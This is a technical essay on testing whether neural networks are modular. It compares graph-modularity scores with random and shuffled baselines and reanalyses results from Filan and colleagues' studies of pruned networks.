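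A newer theorem is more reassuring for graphs with a few strong modules. Bhamidi, Gamarnik and colleagues (2026), in *The stochastic block model has the overlap graph property for modularity*, study random graphs with k built-in modules of equal size, in which two nodes are more likely to share an edge if they belong to the same module. They show that if the mean degree is large, any partition into k groups that scores close enough to Q* is also close to the built-in one. The gap from Q* must be smaller than the drop in modularity from merging two modules. That drop shrinks as 1/k², so the condition is easy to meet with four modules but very demanding with 50.

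Bhamidi and colleagues also show how a search gets stuck. With four modules, a partition that wrongly merges two of them scores 83% of the maximum. To reach the correct partition by moving one node at a time, without using more than four groups, the search has to pass through partitions that score no more than about 78%. An algorithm that only accepts improvements can't do this. Simulated annealing can in principle, but Bhamidi and colleagues prove that a closely related random search, with a fixed low rate of accepting moves that lower the score, would need time that grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

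### Checking whether a partition is stable

Since one run may return any of these partitions, it helps to run the search many times, say 100, with different random seeds. A wide spread of scores means the search is too weak for the graph. If the scores agree, the next step is to compare the partitions.

A common measure for comparing two partitions is the variation of information, the amount of information needed to work out each partition from the other. It is zero when the two are identical. Aref and Mostajabdaveh instead use adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for partitions that agree no more than expected by chance.

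We can also check which parts of the partition are reliable by computing, for each pair of neurons, the share of runs that put them in the same group. A share near 1 or 0 means the runs agree, while a share near one half means the search doesn't settle whether the two neurons belong together. *Enhancing Stability and Assessing Uncertainty in Community Detection through a Consensus-based Approach* (2024) recommends combining runs because one run can reverse the answer given by the run before it.

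But stability isn't evidence that the groups are real. *Quality, Stability, and Selection* (2026) describes an algorithm that gave highly stable results on one real graph, even though it put 80% of the nodes in a single group and 98% of its groups had five members or fewer. The paper also cites the network scientist Tiago Peixoto's warning that if runs produce several quite different kinds of partition, their average may resemble none of them.

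### Why random graphs score high

A search for the highest Q also exploits chance variation in where edges fall. An Erdős–Rényi random graph shows how much this can raise Q, because it has no modules by construction. Every pair of nodes in such a graph has the same probability p of sharing an edge, independently of all other pairs.

In 2004, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, worked through the case of 200 nodes and p = 0.02. The graph has about 400 edges, or four per node. If we divide the nodes at random into seven equal groups, each group has about 8 edges inside it. But the best partition into seven groups has about 36 edges inside each. Together the groups then contain 7 × 36 = 252 of the 400 edges, so

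Q ≈ 252/400 − 1/7 = 0.63 − 0.14 = 0.49

This is well above the 0.3 that many users treat as a sign of real modules.

A group with 36 internal edges instead of 8 would be very surprising if someone had named its members in advance. But there are more than 10^150 ways to divide 200 nodes into seven equal groups. Guimerà and colleagues estimate how many of these divisions would have a given number of internal edges, and raise the number of edges until they expect only one such division. The search finds that division, or one nearly as good.

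They also proposed a formula for a random graph with S nodes:

Q* ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/pS)^(2/3)

For the 200-node graph this gives 0.859 × 0.630 = 0.54, somewhat more than the 0.49 from counting edges. The formula is a guess that connects two cases that could be analysed, so a discrepancy of this size isn't surprising. In a large graph the formula depends only on the mean degree, pS, and Q* falls as pS to the power −2/3.

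### How the score depends on mean degree

The exponent turned out to be wrong. In 2006, Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, borrowed results from the physics of disordered magnets and predicted

Q* ≈ 0.97 × √((1 − p)/pn)

where n is the number of nodes. For the 200-node graph this gives 0.48. With few edges per node the two formulas are fairly close, but here Q* falls as one over the square root of the mean degree, which is slower. McDiarmid and Skerman later proved that the square root is right. For mean degrees of at least 1, and as long as p isn't too close to 1, Q* almost certainly lies between two constants divided by the square root of the mean degree.

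Splitting the nodes into two halves at random shows where the square root comes from. A node with d edges has about d/2 neighbours in each half, but chance typically makes these numbers differ by about √d. Moving nodes to the half where they have more neighbours therefore brings roughly an extra √d of every d edges inside the groups, a share of 1/√d. McDiarmid and Skerman prove the lower limit by analysing a simple algorithm of this kind, which swaps pairs of nodes between the halves.

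Their proof left the upper constant huge and hard to compute. Rybarczyk and Sulkowska (2025), in *New bounds on the modularity of G(n, p)*, brought it down to 3.06, so Q* is almost certainly below 3.06/√(np) in a large random graph. The table compares this limit with the two formulas for large graphs in which p is small:

| Mean degree | Guimerà and colleagues | Reichardt and Bornholdt | Proven upper limit |
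|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.630 | 0.485 | none (the bound exceeds 1) |
| 16 | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.765 |
| 100 | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.306 |
| 400 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.153 |

Rybarczyk and Sulkowska also prove a lower limit of about 0.763/√(np) when the mean degree is large. At a mean degree of 400 this is 0.038, so the older formula is too low there. The upper limit is reliable but loose, and it is uninformative until the mean degree exceeds about 9.4. Reichardt and Bornholdt's prediction is more useful for a realistic estimate, although its constant of 0.97 remains unproven. It implies that any large random graph with a mean degree below about ten will pass the 0.3 rule.

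Q* is close to 1, the maximum, for a large random graph with a mean degree of at most about 1. Such a graph consists of small, disconnected pieces. If each piece is a group, every edge lies inside a group, and each group has only a tiny share of the total degree. Q* falls gradually as the mean degree rises, and is still above 0.84 at a mean degree of 1.1, according to McDiarmid and Skerman's results.

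This matters for neural networks because pruning removes edges. The standard network of Filan and colleagues has about 440 possible edges per node, and pruning 90% of the weights leaves about 44. For random graphs of the same size and density, with every edge given weight 1, Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula predicts that Q* rises from 0.04 before pruning to 0.14 after, so the score more than triples even if the pruning is random. These figures ignore the layers, which raise the score further.

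Uneven weights have a similar effect. Reichardt and Bornholdt's derivation uses only the mean and standard deviation of the connections over all pairs of nodes, so it should extend to weighted graphs in this form:

Q* ≈ 0.97 × (standard deviation/mean)/√n

where a missing edge counts as a weight of zero. Take 1,000 nodes with an edge between every pair. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives zero, which is correct. If one weight in a hundred, chosen at random, is 100 times heavier than the others, it gives 0.15. A few heavy weights thus work much like pruning, because the light edges hardly count. Training can easily produce such weights, and they raise Q* wherever they happen to be.

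McDiarmid and Skerman suggest that, at a minimum, a partition shouldn't count as significant unless it scores higher than a typical Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density. This test is weak for a trained network, whose layers and uneven degrees also affect Q*. A proper baseline needs networks that share these features. No formula gives their scores, so we have to generate the networks and search each one for its best partition.

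### Searching the baseline equally hard

The baseline networks need the same search as the trained network, with the same algorithm, settings, number of runs, and rule for choosing among the runs. If we keep the best of 100 runs for the trained network, we have to do the same for every baseline network. Filan and colleagues follow this rule by clustering each shuffled network and computing its n-cut, as they do for the trained one.

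The choice of search algorithm can by itself produce a difference in Q* that looks significant. Traag and colleagues ran Louvain and Leiden ten times each on DBLP, a co-authorship network of 317,080 computer scientists. The best scores were 0.8262 for Louvain and 0.8387 for Leiden, a gap of 0.0125. In random graphs with as many edges as DBLP, about a million, Q* varies by chance with a standard deviation of at most about 0.002. If a study used Leiden for the trained network and Louvain for the baseline, a gap of 0.0125 caused entirely by the software would therefore look highly significant.

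Even with the same search, a heuristic may fall further short of Q* on random graphs than on modular ones, as the results of Aref and Mostajabdaveh suggest. If so, the baseline scores will be too low and the trained network's lead will look larger than it is. This can't produce a false positive by itself, because a trained network no different from the baseline networks would have the same shortfall. The remedy is to search more thoroughly on both the trained and baseline networks until the baseline scores stop rising.

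## Choosing a baseline from untrained or shuffled networks

A baseline for a trained network has to come from other networks with the same layers. Researchers can get these in four ways. They can draw fresh random weights, shuffle the trained weights within each layer, shuffle only the weights that survived pruning, or train the same architecture on data that contains nothing to learn. Each way keeps different features of the trained network, so each comparison tests something different:

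| Baseline | What it keeps | What it destroys | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation baseline | The layers and the starting spread of weights | Everything that training and pruning changed | Whether the score has changed since training began |
| Layerwise shuffle | The layers and each layer's full set of weights, zeros included | Which neurons each weight connects | Whether the arrangement of the weights matters, or only their sizes |
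| Topology-preserving shuffle | All of the above, plus which pairs of neurons are connected | Which connection has which weight | Whether the heavy weights sit inside groups, given the surviving connections |
| Training on unlearnable data | The layers, the training method and the pruning schedule | Any pattern that the network could learn | Whether training raises the score even when the network learns nothing |

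To see how the two shuffles differ, suppose a pruned layer has four inputs and four outputs. Inputs 1 and 2 each connect only to outputs 1 and 2, and inputs 3 and 4 each connect only to outputs 3 and 4. The weight matrix then has eight non-zero entries and eight zeros, and the graph splits into two groups with an n-cut of 0.

A layerwise shuffle scatters the eight non-zero weights over all 16 positions. Only about one placement in 700 produces two separate blocks like these, so the trained layer looks far more modular than its shuffles. A topology-preserving shuffle only rearranges the non-zero weights among the positions they already occupy. The two blocks therefore stay separate every time, the n-cut stays at 0, and the trained layer looks no more modular than its baseline. The modules are real in both comparisons, but they consist of the pattern of connections, which a topology-preserving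 shuffle keeps.

### The design of the main study

Filan and colleagues used all four baselines, which makes their 2021 study the best worked case. They call a network with a low n-cut "absolutely clusterable" and a network with a lower n-cut than its layerwise shuffles "relatively clusterable". Most of their experiments use MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothing in the same format. For the fully connected networks, the procedure was:

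1. Train a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons for 20 epochs (passes through the training data).
2. Train it for another 20 epochs while pruning, raising the share of weights set to zero from 50% to 90%.
3. Build the weight graph, divide it into 12 groups by spectral clustering, and compute the n-cut.
4. Shuffle the trained weights within each layer, then cluster the shuffled network in the same way. Do this 50 times.
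5. Repeat everything for five training runs per condition.

They scored the networks just before pruning and again at the end. They included pruning because pressure to have few connections is one proposed cause of modularity in animals. The conditions were no regularisation, dropout with half the neurons switched off at a time, and two penalties on large weights (L1 and L2). For the initialisation baseline, they computed the n-cuts of 100 untrained networks, which fell between 10.2 and 10.4.

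They also trained two kinds of convolutional network. The small ones have three convolutional layers of 64 channels. The larger ones follow the VGG design and classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In these networks, the shuffle moves each small grid of weights intact to a different pair of channels.

An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups instead of 12, with 320 shuffles and ten runs per condition. Its n-cuts are on a different scale because the number of groups differs, so a score of 2.0 in that version and 8.9 in the later one can describe equally modular networks.

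### What they found

The table gives average n-cuts from the 2021 version. A lower n-cut means a more modular network. The last column gives the number of runs in which the trained network scored below all 50 of its shuffles.

| Network | Untrained | Trained | Layerwise shuffles | Runs below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.2 to 10.4 | 10.024 | 10.165 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 10.2 to 10.4 | 8.880 | 9.183 | 5 of 5 |
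| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout | 10.2 to 10.4 | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 10.2 to 10.4 | 8.350 | 9.247 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.90 to 10.95 | 10.687 | 10.673 | 0 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 10.90 to 10.95 | 10.462 | 10.034 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 8.45 to 8.63 | 8.844 | 8.283 | 0 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 8.45 to 8.63 | 6.341 | 7.977 | 5 of 5 |

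The fully connected networks score below both baselines in all four rows. The pattern is the same on Fashion-MNIST, with 8.110 against 9.131 for pruned networks with dropout.

These differences are consistent, but most are small. In the MNIST networks pruned and trained without dropout, if a group is chosen at random and then an edge end within it, the edge has a 74% chance of leading to another group. The chance is 77% for shuffled versions of these networks and about 86% for untrained networks. For pruned networks trained with dropout, it is 70%. So even in the more modular of these networks, most of a typical group's connection weight leads to other groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which seems a fair description of these as well.

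Dropout roughly tripled the gap between the pruned networks and their shuffles, from 0.30 to 0.90. This is surprising because dropout discourages a neuron from relying on a few inputs that might disappear, which one might expect to spread the weights out and blur any groups. Neither version of the study explains the increase. Lange and colleagues suspected that dropout turns units into near-copies of each other, which could also be the reason here, since copies would share the same heavy connections.

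In the small convolutional networks, the two baselines lead to opposite conclusions. The pruned networks score 10.462, below the untrained range of 10.90 to 10.95. Since a lower score means a more modular network, training and pruning seem to have made them more modular. But randomly shuffling the same weights lowers the score further, to 10.034, so the trained networks are less modular than the shuffled ones. The same is true with dropout, where the trained networks score 10.267 and the shuffled ones 10.073.

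The pruned VGG networks with dropout score well below their shuffles, at 6.341 compared with 7.977. An edge end has a 53% chance of leading out of its group in these networks and a 66% chance in their shuffles. However, the result requires both pruning and dropout. With dropout but no pruning, the VGG networks score higher than their shuffles and untrained networks, so they are less modular than both. Filan and colleagues note that dropout is standard practice and pruning is not, so the positive result doesn't apply to VGG networks as people normally train them.

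Without dropout, the pruned VGG networks score 8.133 and their shuffles average 3.603. Randomly placed weights are unlikely to form such well-separated groups. L1 regularisation produces similarly low shuffle scores, and the next section explains how a few very heavy weights can cause them.

### Why a drop since initialisation proves little

The n-cut of the MNIST networks falls from about 10.3 before training to 8.880 at the end, but the initialisation baseline alone can't show whether learning about digits organised the neurons into modules. To check this, Filan and colleagues trained the same architecture on 60,000 images of pure noise with random labels from 0 to 9. These images had no edges, strokes or other regularities for the network to learn.

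The networks' accuracy on the training data stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. Before pruning, their average n-cut was 10.289, in the middle of the untrained range. So running the training algorithm doesn't by itself make a network more modular. Training for 1,000 epochs instead of 20 made no difference (10.267).

Pruning reduced the networks' n-cut to 9.336, almost a full point below the untrained range, even though these networks had learned nothing and so could not contain modules for recognising anything. Their layerwise shuffles average 9.326, practically the same, so sparsity alone can account for the drop. An investigator who compared the pruned networks only with untrained ones would have wrongly concluded that they contained learned modules.

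We can use the shuffles to split each network's total drop into two parts. One part also appears in the shuffles, so it comes from the zeros and the sizes of the remaining weights. The other part comes from where the weights are. This table takes 10.3, the middle of the untrained range, as the starting point:

| Pruned network | Total drop | Also in the shuffles | Due to arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
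| Noise it could not learn | 0.96 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| MNIST | 1.42 | 1.12 | 0.30 |
| MNIST with dropout | 1.95 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Noise it memorised | 1.55 | 1.15 | 0.41 |

For MNIST without dropout, about four-fifths of the apparent gain in modularity is unrelated to the arrangement of the network's weights. With dropout, the share is a little over half.

The last row comes from a third experiment with noise, in which Filan and colleagues used only 3,000 images, kept them in the same order in every epoch, and trained for 100 epochs before pruning and 100 during it. Without dropout, all ten networks memorised every label. Their average n-cut was 8.746, against 9.154 for their shuffles, and each network scored below all of its own shuffles.

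Filan and colleagues conclude that modularity is a by-product of learning or memorisation and doesn't come automatically with training. The two noise experiments differed in the number and order of images as well as in whether the network learned. But the amount of training can't explain the result, because the networks that memorised had only about 2,300 updates before pruning, at 128 images per update, while those that learned nothing had about 9,400. The runs with dropout support the same conclusion less clearly. Only some of those networks memorised the labels, average accuracy was 21%, and six out of ten scored below all their shuffles.

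In the 2020 version's 1,000-epoch experiment, four of 20 networks had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their shuffles, even though they had learned nothing. If the networks were no different from their shuffles, we would expect far less than one such network among the 20. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls the result "somewhat ambiguous". In the 2021 version, which used 12 groups, none of the 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles.

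I think the memorisation result matters more for interpretation than the one about unlearnable data. Noise images with random labels contain no subtasks for different modules to handle, yet the gap between trained and shuffled networks is larger for memorised noise (0.41) than for real digits without dropout (0.30). A network can therefore be relatively clusterable without having learned any modular structure from its task.

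### More ways for raw scores to mislead

Comparing two trained networks by their raw n-cuts has the same weakness as comparing one with its initialisation. Filan and colleagues tested whether a task with two separate parts produces more modular networks. They squeezed two images side by side into one. In the two-part task, the images came from random classes and the network had to give the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. In the control task, both images came from the same class and the network only had to name it.

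With digits, pruned networks trained on the two-part task had a lower n-cut than the control networks (8.460 against 8.923) and a larger gap from their shuffles (0.72 against 0.11). With clothing, the control networks had the lower n-cut (8.447 against 8.637), but the two-part networks had the larger gap (0.41 against 0.35). The clothing results therefore support the hypothesis only if we allow for the different weights that the two tasks produce, and even then the difference is slight.

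Filan and colleagues also tried a training penalty that directly rewards networks for being easy to divide, using a smaller architecture. Without pruning, the penalty lowered the networks' average n-cut from 10.020 to 8.93, but the average for their shuffles fell further, from 10.035 to 8.14. The penalised networks were therefore less modular than random arrangements of their own weights. The paper describes them as more clusterable in both the absolute and the relative sense, but the relative claim holds only after pruning, when the penalised networks scored 5.51 against 6.31 for their shuffles and the ordinary ones scored 7.11 against 7.43.

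The number of groups can affect whether networks appear more or less modular than they were at initialisation. When Filan and colleagues used 12 groups, the MNIST networks without dropout scored below the whole untrained range before pruning, meaning they looked more modular. With four groups, in the 2020 version, similar networks averaged 2.44, near the top of an untrained range of 2.3 to 2.45, so they looked slightly less modular than a typical untrained network.

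### Which connections survive, and where the heavy weights are

Pruning removes the smallest weights, so training influences which connections survive. A pruned network's modules could depend only on which connections survive, not on the sizes of their weights. Filan and colleagues tested this with topology-preserving shuffles. They concluded from plots of representative networks that trained networks are more clusterable than these shuffles, which are in turn more clusterable than layerwise shuffles. They took this second result as a sign that pruning removes "the right weights" to promote modularity.

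*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* makes the same claim in its main text, but contradicts it in an appendix. There it says that for MNIST without dropout, the trained pattern of connections is on average less clusterable than a layerwise shuffle. The appendix also lists the scores of all ten networks in each condition, so we can check by averaging them. These n-cuts are for pruned networks and four groups:

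| Condition | Trained | Topology-preserving shuffles | Layerwise shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.000 | 2.068 | 2.042 |
| MNIST, dropout | 1.840 | 1.905 | 2.037 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.880 | 1.943 | 1.993 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 1.726 | 1.794 | 2.015 |

The appendix is right that, for MNIST without dropout, the topology-preserving shuffles have the higher average n-cut, and this is true of nine of the ten networks. The general claim holds on average in the other three conditions, but the main text of both versions overstates it. A plot of one representative network can easily hide this exception, because the tenth MNIST network follows the general claim (2.024 against 2.040). The result might be different with the 12 groups used in the 2021 version, but that version shows only representative networks for this test.

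In the MNIST networks without dropout, the connections that survive pruning are slightly harder to divide into groups than random ones would be. These networks are more modular than their layerwise shuffles only because the heavier weights tend to lie inside the groups.

In every condition in the table, the trained networks score between 0.06 and 0.07 below their topology-preserving shuffles. Dropout hardly changes this difference, but it does change the pattern of surviving connections, which accounts for about 0.13 of the total gap of 0.20 on MNIST and 0.22 of 0.29 on Fashion-MNIST. The dropout networks on MNIST already scored below their shuffles before pruning (2.23 against 2.35), so pruning probably turned an existing pattern of light and heavy weights into a pattern of absent and present connections, rather than creating the modules.

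The choice between these two shuffles can reverse the conclusion about a single network. One of the MNIST networks trained without dropout scored 2.073, which makes it less modular than its layerwise shuffles, which averaged 2.050, but more modular than its topology-preserving shuffles, which averaged 2.094. On Fashion-MNIST without dropout, all ten networks scored below every one of their layerwise shuffles, but none scored below all of its topology-preserving shuffles.

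The choice between the two shuffles makes almost no difference for unpruned networks, because hardly any of their weights are exactly zero.

### Testing a baseline on networks with built-in modules

A good way to judge a baseline is to try it on networks that should have modules. Filan and colleagues made some while testing whether changing the starting weights could encourage modularity. They randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. Then they multiplied the starting weight between two neurons by 4.6 if the tags matched and by 0.6 if they didn't, which keeps the average size of the weights the same, and trained the networks as usual.

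On MNIST, the pruned fully connected networks that started this way ended with an n-cut of 5.750, while their shuffles averaged 9.200, so comparison with layerwise shuffles can detect strong modules. The gap of 3.45 is more than ten times the gap of 0.30 for ordinary pruned networks, which suggests that the ordinary networks' modules are much weaker.

The results for the small convolutional networks are more worrying. Filan and colleagues used milder factors for them, 2.8 and 0.8. Before pruning, all five MNIST networks had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles, but after pruning none did, and their average n-cut was 10.148, compared with 10.001 for the shuffles.

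Some of the built-in structure seems to have survived pruning and further training, although the comparison with shuffles didn't reveal it. Pruned networks with ordinary starting weights scored 10.462, and their shuffles averaged 10.034. The tagged networks scored about 0.3 lower than the ordinary ones, while the two sets of shuffles scored nearly the same. So a convolutional network that scores worse than its shuffles may still have modules.

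### Reporting several baselines together

Since no single baseline separates all these effects, it is best to report the trained score next to several of them. The combination of results is more informative than any one comparison:

- **Below the untrained range but level with the layerwise shuffles:** the change comes from sparsity or the sizes of the weights, as in the networks trained on unlearnable noise.
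- **Below the layerwise shuffles but level with the topology-preserving ones:** the groups lie in the pattern of surviving connections.
- **Below both kinds of shuffle:** the heavier weights also tend to fall inside groups.
- **Below the untrained range but above the layerwise shuffles:** the baselines conflict, as they do for the small convolutional networks. The report should say so, and the likeliest place to look for a cause is a difference in how evenly the weights are spread among neurons.

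Networks trained on unlearnable data take the most compute of the four baselines, because each one needs a full training run. They are worth using to test whether learning produces modules, but shuffled networks are enough to test only whether the trained weights form groups.

Some practical details affect whether the comparison is fair.

A baseline is more reliable with many untrained networks, because a few random starts may not represent the full range. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares each trained network with three untrained ones. It studies not modularity but simplicial complexes, which are geometric objects that it constructs from very small networks. The sizes of the untrained complexes vary strongly between random starts, and in one architecture, five of 12 were larger than their trained counterparts. Using a single untrained network per architecture could have led to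 opposite conclusions, depending on the random start. The 100 untrained networks of Filan and colleagues are a much safer baseline.

A random baseline should match the size of the trained weights, because training can change their size by different amounts in different layers, which alters the graph even if the arrangement stays random. To deal with this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, added a baseline between initialisation and shuffling. They replaced each weight matrix of a trained language model with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.

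One study of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into features people can interpret, compared a trained model with its true initialisation and with models given matched random weights. On several measures, the models with matched weights came closer to the trained model. The researchers suspect this is because the matched weights have the right overall size. Using only the true initialisation would have overestimated the effect of training. The study did not test modularity, for which a layerwise shuffle is an even closer match because it also keeps the zeros and any unusually heavy weights.

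A good set of baselines changes one feature at a time. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It tests how structure affects performance in an artificial network built from the wiring of the 297 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. One baseline rewires the network while keeping the number of connections at each neuron, another keeps the wiring and shuffles the weights, and a third does both. A table lists what each baseline preserves and why it was included, which readers of a modularity study also need to know.

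It is safer to normalise the trained network and build its graph before shuffling the edges. If a modularity study shuffled the weights first and then normalised each neuron's incoming weights, the shuffled graphs would no longer contain the same set of weights as the trained one. Churchland and colleagues had a similar problem because they rescaled every network to a common standard after shuffling it. Shuffling had changed how much rescaling each network needed, so the shuffled networks ended up with different overall weight sizes from the original. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the rescaling. Filan and colleagues use the safer order for convolutional networks, folding in batch normalisation before they shuffle.

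A gap between the modularity scores of a trained network and its shuffled version is not evidence about function. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) applied seven kinds of shuffle to small trained networks and measured the effect on accuracy. On the easy task of telling the digit 0 from 7, accuracy stayed high when a shuffle changed the sizes of the weights but kept their signs in place. Shuffles that moved the signs reduced accuracy to chance. On the harder task of telling 7 from 9, even the shuffle that kept the signs in place reduced accuracy by almost 50 percentage points.

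The usual weight graph ignores signs, so flipping the signs of weights could ruin a network's answers without changing the graph. On an easy task, shuffling the network could also remove most of its measured modularity without affecting its answers much. Testing whether the groups do anything useful requires a separate experiment, such as disabling one group and measuring how much performance drops.

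A layerwise shuffle spreads heavy weights evenly among a layer's neurons, so a neuron with an unusually high degree (total connection weight) in the trained network will usually have an ordinary one afterwards. A topology-preserving shuffle keeps the number of connections at each neuron but not their total weight. If training produces a few neurons with very high degrees, both shuffles remove those high degrees along with any modules, and a difference in n-cut could be due to the loss of either.

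## How unequal neuron degrees distort the comparison

Filan and colleagues trained some of their MNIST networks with L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of every weight, and got contradictory results. Before pruning, these networks average an n-cut of 9.06, well below the untrained range of 10.2 to 10.4, so training seems to have made them more modular. But their layerwise shuffles average 6.50, so they are also much less modular than random arrangements of their own weights. Pruning widens the gap, to 10.063 for the trained networks against 2.72 for the shuffles. An edge followed from a neuron has an 84% chance of leaving that neuron's group in the pruned networks and a 23% chance in their shuffles.

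L2 regularisation gives less consistent results. The table shows average n-cuts from Filan and colleagues. In the last two rows, the network receives two numbers and has to compute 512 polynomials of them.

| Network and penalty | Trained | Shuffles | Trained, pruned | Shuffles, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 10.063 | 2.72 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, L2 | 9.639 | 9.387 | 8.335 | 8.599 |
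| Small convolutional, MNIST, L1 | 10.31 | 5.30 | 9.31 | 3.05 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, L2 | 8.050 | 10.252 | 10.754 | 9.764 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, L1 | 5.294 | 2.074 | 4.701 | 0.741 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, L2 | 8.548 | 2.104 | 8.701 | 1.730 |
| Fully connected, polynomials, L1 | 9.210 | 9.278 | 6.665 | 8.468 |
| Fully connected, polynomials, L2 | 8.115 | 9.867 | 8.438 | 9.800 |

The trained networks are less modular than their shuffles in ten of these 16 comparisons. Filan and colleagues write that the two penalties have "irregular effects" but don't propose a mechanism. A likely one is that training concentrates heavy weights on a few neurons, and the shuffle spreads them out again.

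### Heavy weights on a few neurons

In the pruned MNIST networks, 90% of the weights are zero with or without the L1 penalty, but the average score of the shuffled networks is 2.72 with the penalty and 9.183 without it. Shuffling removes any effect of how the weights are arranged, so the difference must come mainly from the sizes of the surviving weights. The penalty probably leaves a few large weights and many tiny ones.

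Suppose each 256 × 256 matrix between two hidden layers has 100 weights that are much larger than the rest. If we scatter them at random, a hidden neuron has on average 0.4 heavy connections to the layer before and 0.4 to the layer after. Like other very sparse random graphs, the network then splits into small pieces that make good groups. But the same 100 weights could instead join ten neurons in one layer to ten in the next, with every possible connection present, forming a dense cluster with no good place to cut.

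A smaller case lets us check this exactly. Take a layer with four inputs and four outputs, and give it four connections of equal weight. If they form a 2 × 2 block, two inputs each connect to the same two outputs. McDiarmid and Skerman list graphs of this kind, in which every node of one class connects to every node of the other, among those with Q* = 0. If instead no two connections share a neuron, the graph consists of four separate pairs. All the weight lies inside the pairs, and each pair has a quarter of the total degree, so

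Q = 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75

The best n-cuts for two groups are 1 for the block and 0 for the pairs, so the n-cut ranks them the same way.

There are 1,820 ways to place four connections in this layer. These arrangements have an average Q* of 0.386, and only 44 have a Q* of zero. A layerwise shuffle would therefore make the block look much less modular than chance and the four pairs look much more modular, although the two layers contain the same weights.

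### Does training create such neurons?

Some evidence suggests that training makes neuron degrees more unequal. *Deep learning systems as complex networks* (2018) reports the total weight at each neuron before and after a network learned MNIST. The totals had a bell-shaped distribution before training and developed long upper tails. These totals count negative weights as negative, so they are only a rough guide to degrees in the usual weight graph.

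There is also a plausible explanation for the effect of L2 regularisation. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with Adam, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. Without a penalty, 3% of the channels never responded to any training image. The share was 48% with an L2 strength of 0.00001 and 71% with 0.0001. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a channel which responds to few images rarely gets an update that improves its answers, while the penalty shrinks its weights at every step. Filan and colleagues also used Adam, with an L2 strength between these two values.

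Silent channels can't explain the whole anomaly. If 70% of the channels in each layer are silent, the active ones still have 9% of all possible connections among them. If those connections were scattered over a layer of 512 channels, each channel would have dozens of them, far too many for an n-cut of 2.1, so the surviving weights must also be very uneven.

The evidence for L1 is weaker. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) compared L1 with a penalty designed to remove whole neurons. That penalty either removed a neuron or kept it active, whereas L1 left many near-zero weights on active neurons. So L1 doesn't simply confine the weight to a few neurons, although it could still leave some neurons with much more weight than others.

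The exceptions in the table fit the explanation reasonably well. On the polynomial task, and in the unpruned convolutional networks with L2, the shuffles score between 8.4 and 10.3, so the weights are probably not very uneven. The trained networks are more modular than their shuffles in all these cases, and large reversals occur only where the shuffles score very low.

Smaller reversals occur even without a penalty. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports that five of ten fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout were less modular than every one of their 320 shuffles. The shuffles averaged 2.00, about the same as on the other datasets, so unusually heavy weights do not explain this result. Unequal degrees could explain it, but testing this requires shuffles that keep each neuron's degree.

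### Why the degree correction in Q isn't enough

Q's correction for degrees does not solve this problem, because it uses each graph's own degrees. Comparing the Q* of a trained network with that of its layerwise shuffles means comparing graphs with different degree distributions, and the distribution affects how high a search can push Q by chance.

Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, derived the size of this effect for large random graphs without modules:

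Q* ≈ 0.97 × mean(√k)/mean(k)

where k is a node's degree. As before, chance lets a node with k edges bring roughly √k extra edges into its group. The total gain is therefore proportional to the sum of √k, and dividing by the sum of k gives the gain as a share of all edges. A node with 100 edges gains only five times as much as a node with four, although it has 25 times as many edges. A graph with a few highly connected nodes, or hubs, therefore has a lower Q* than a graph with the same number of edges spread evenly.

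| Degrees in a large random graph | Mean degree | mean(√k)/mean(k) | Predicted Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes 52 | 52 | 0.139 | 0.135 |
| Half 4, half 100 | 52 | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| 90% with 4, 10% with 484 | 52 | 0.077 | 0.075 |

Q* falls by almost half from the first row to the last, even though none of these graphs has any modules. If training creates hubs and the shuffle removes them, this difference in degrees alone raises the shuffled network's Q* relative to the trained network's.

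Reichardt and Bornholdt checked the formula on random graphs of 10,000 nodes, some with fairly even degrees and some with a few nodes that had up to 1,000 edges. All the results fell on a single curve when they divided each graph's score by mean(√k)/mean(k), but not when they divided it by a function of the mean degree alone. The derivation assumes dense graphs, and sparse graphs score somewhat higher than the formula predicts.

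Proven results for graphs with hubs are less precise. McDiarmid and Skerman describe a model in which each new node is more likely to connect to nodes that already have many edges. For a large mean degree d, its Q* lies between a constant times 1/√d and another constant times √(log d)/√d. Hubs therefore hardly change how fast Q* falls as a graph gets denser. But a trained network and its shuffles have the same density, so a difference in the constant is enough to bias the comparison.

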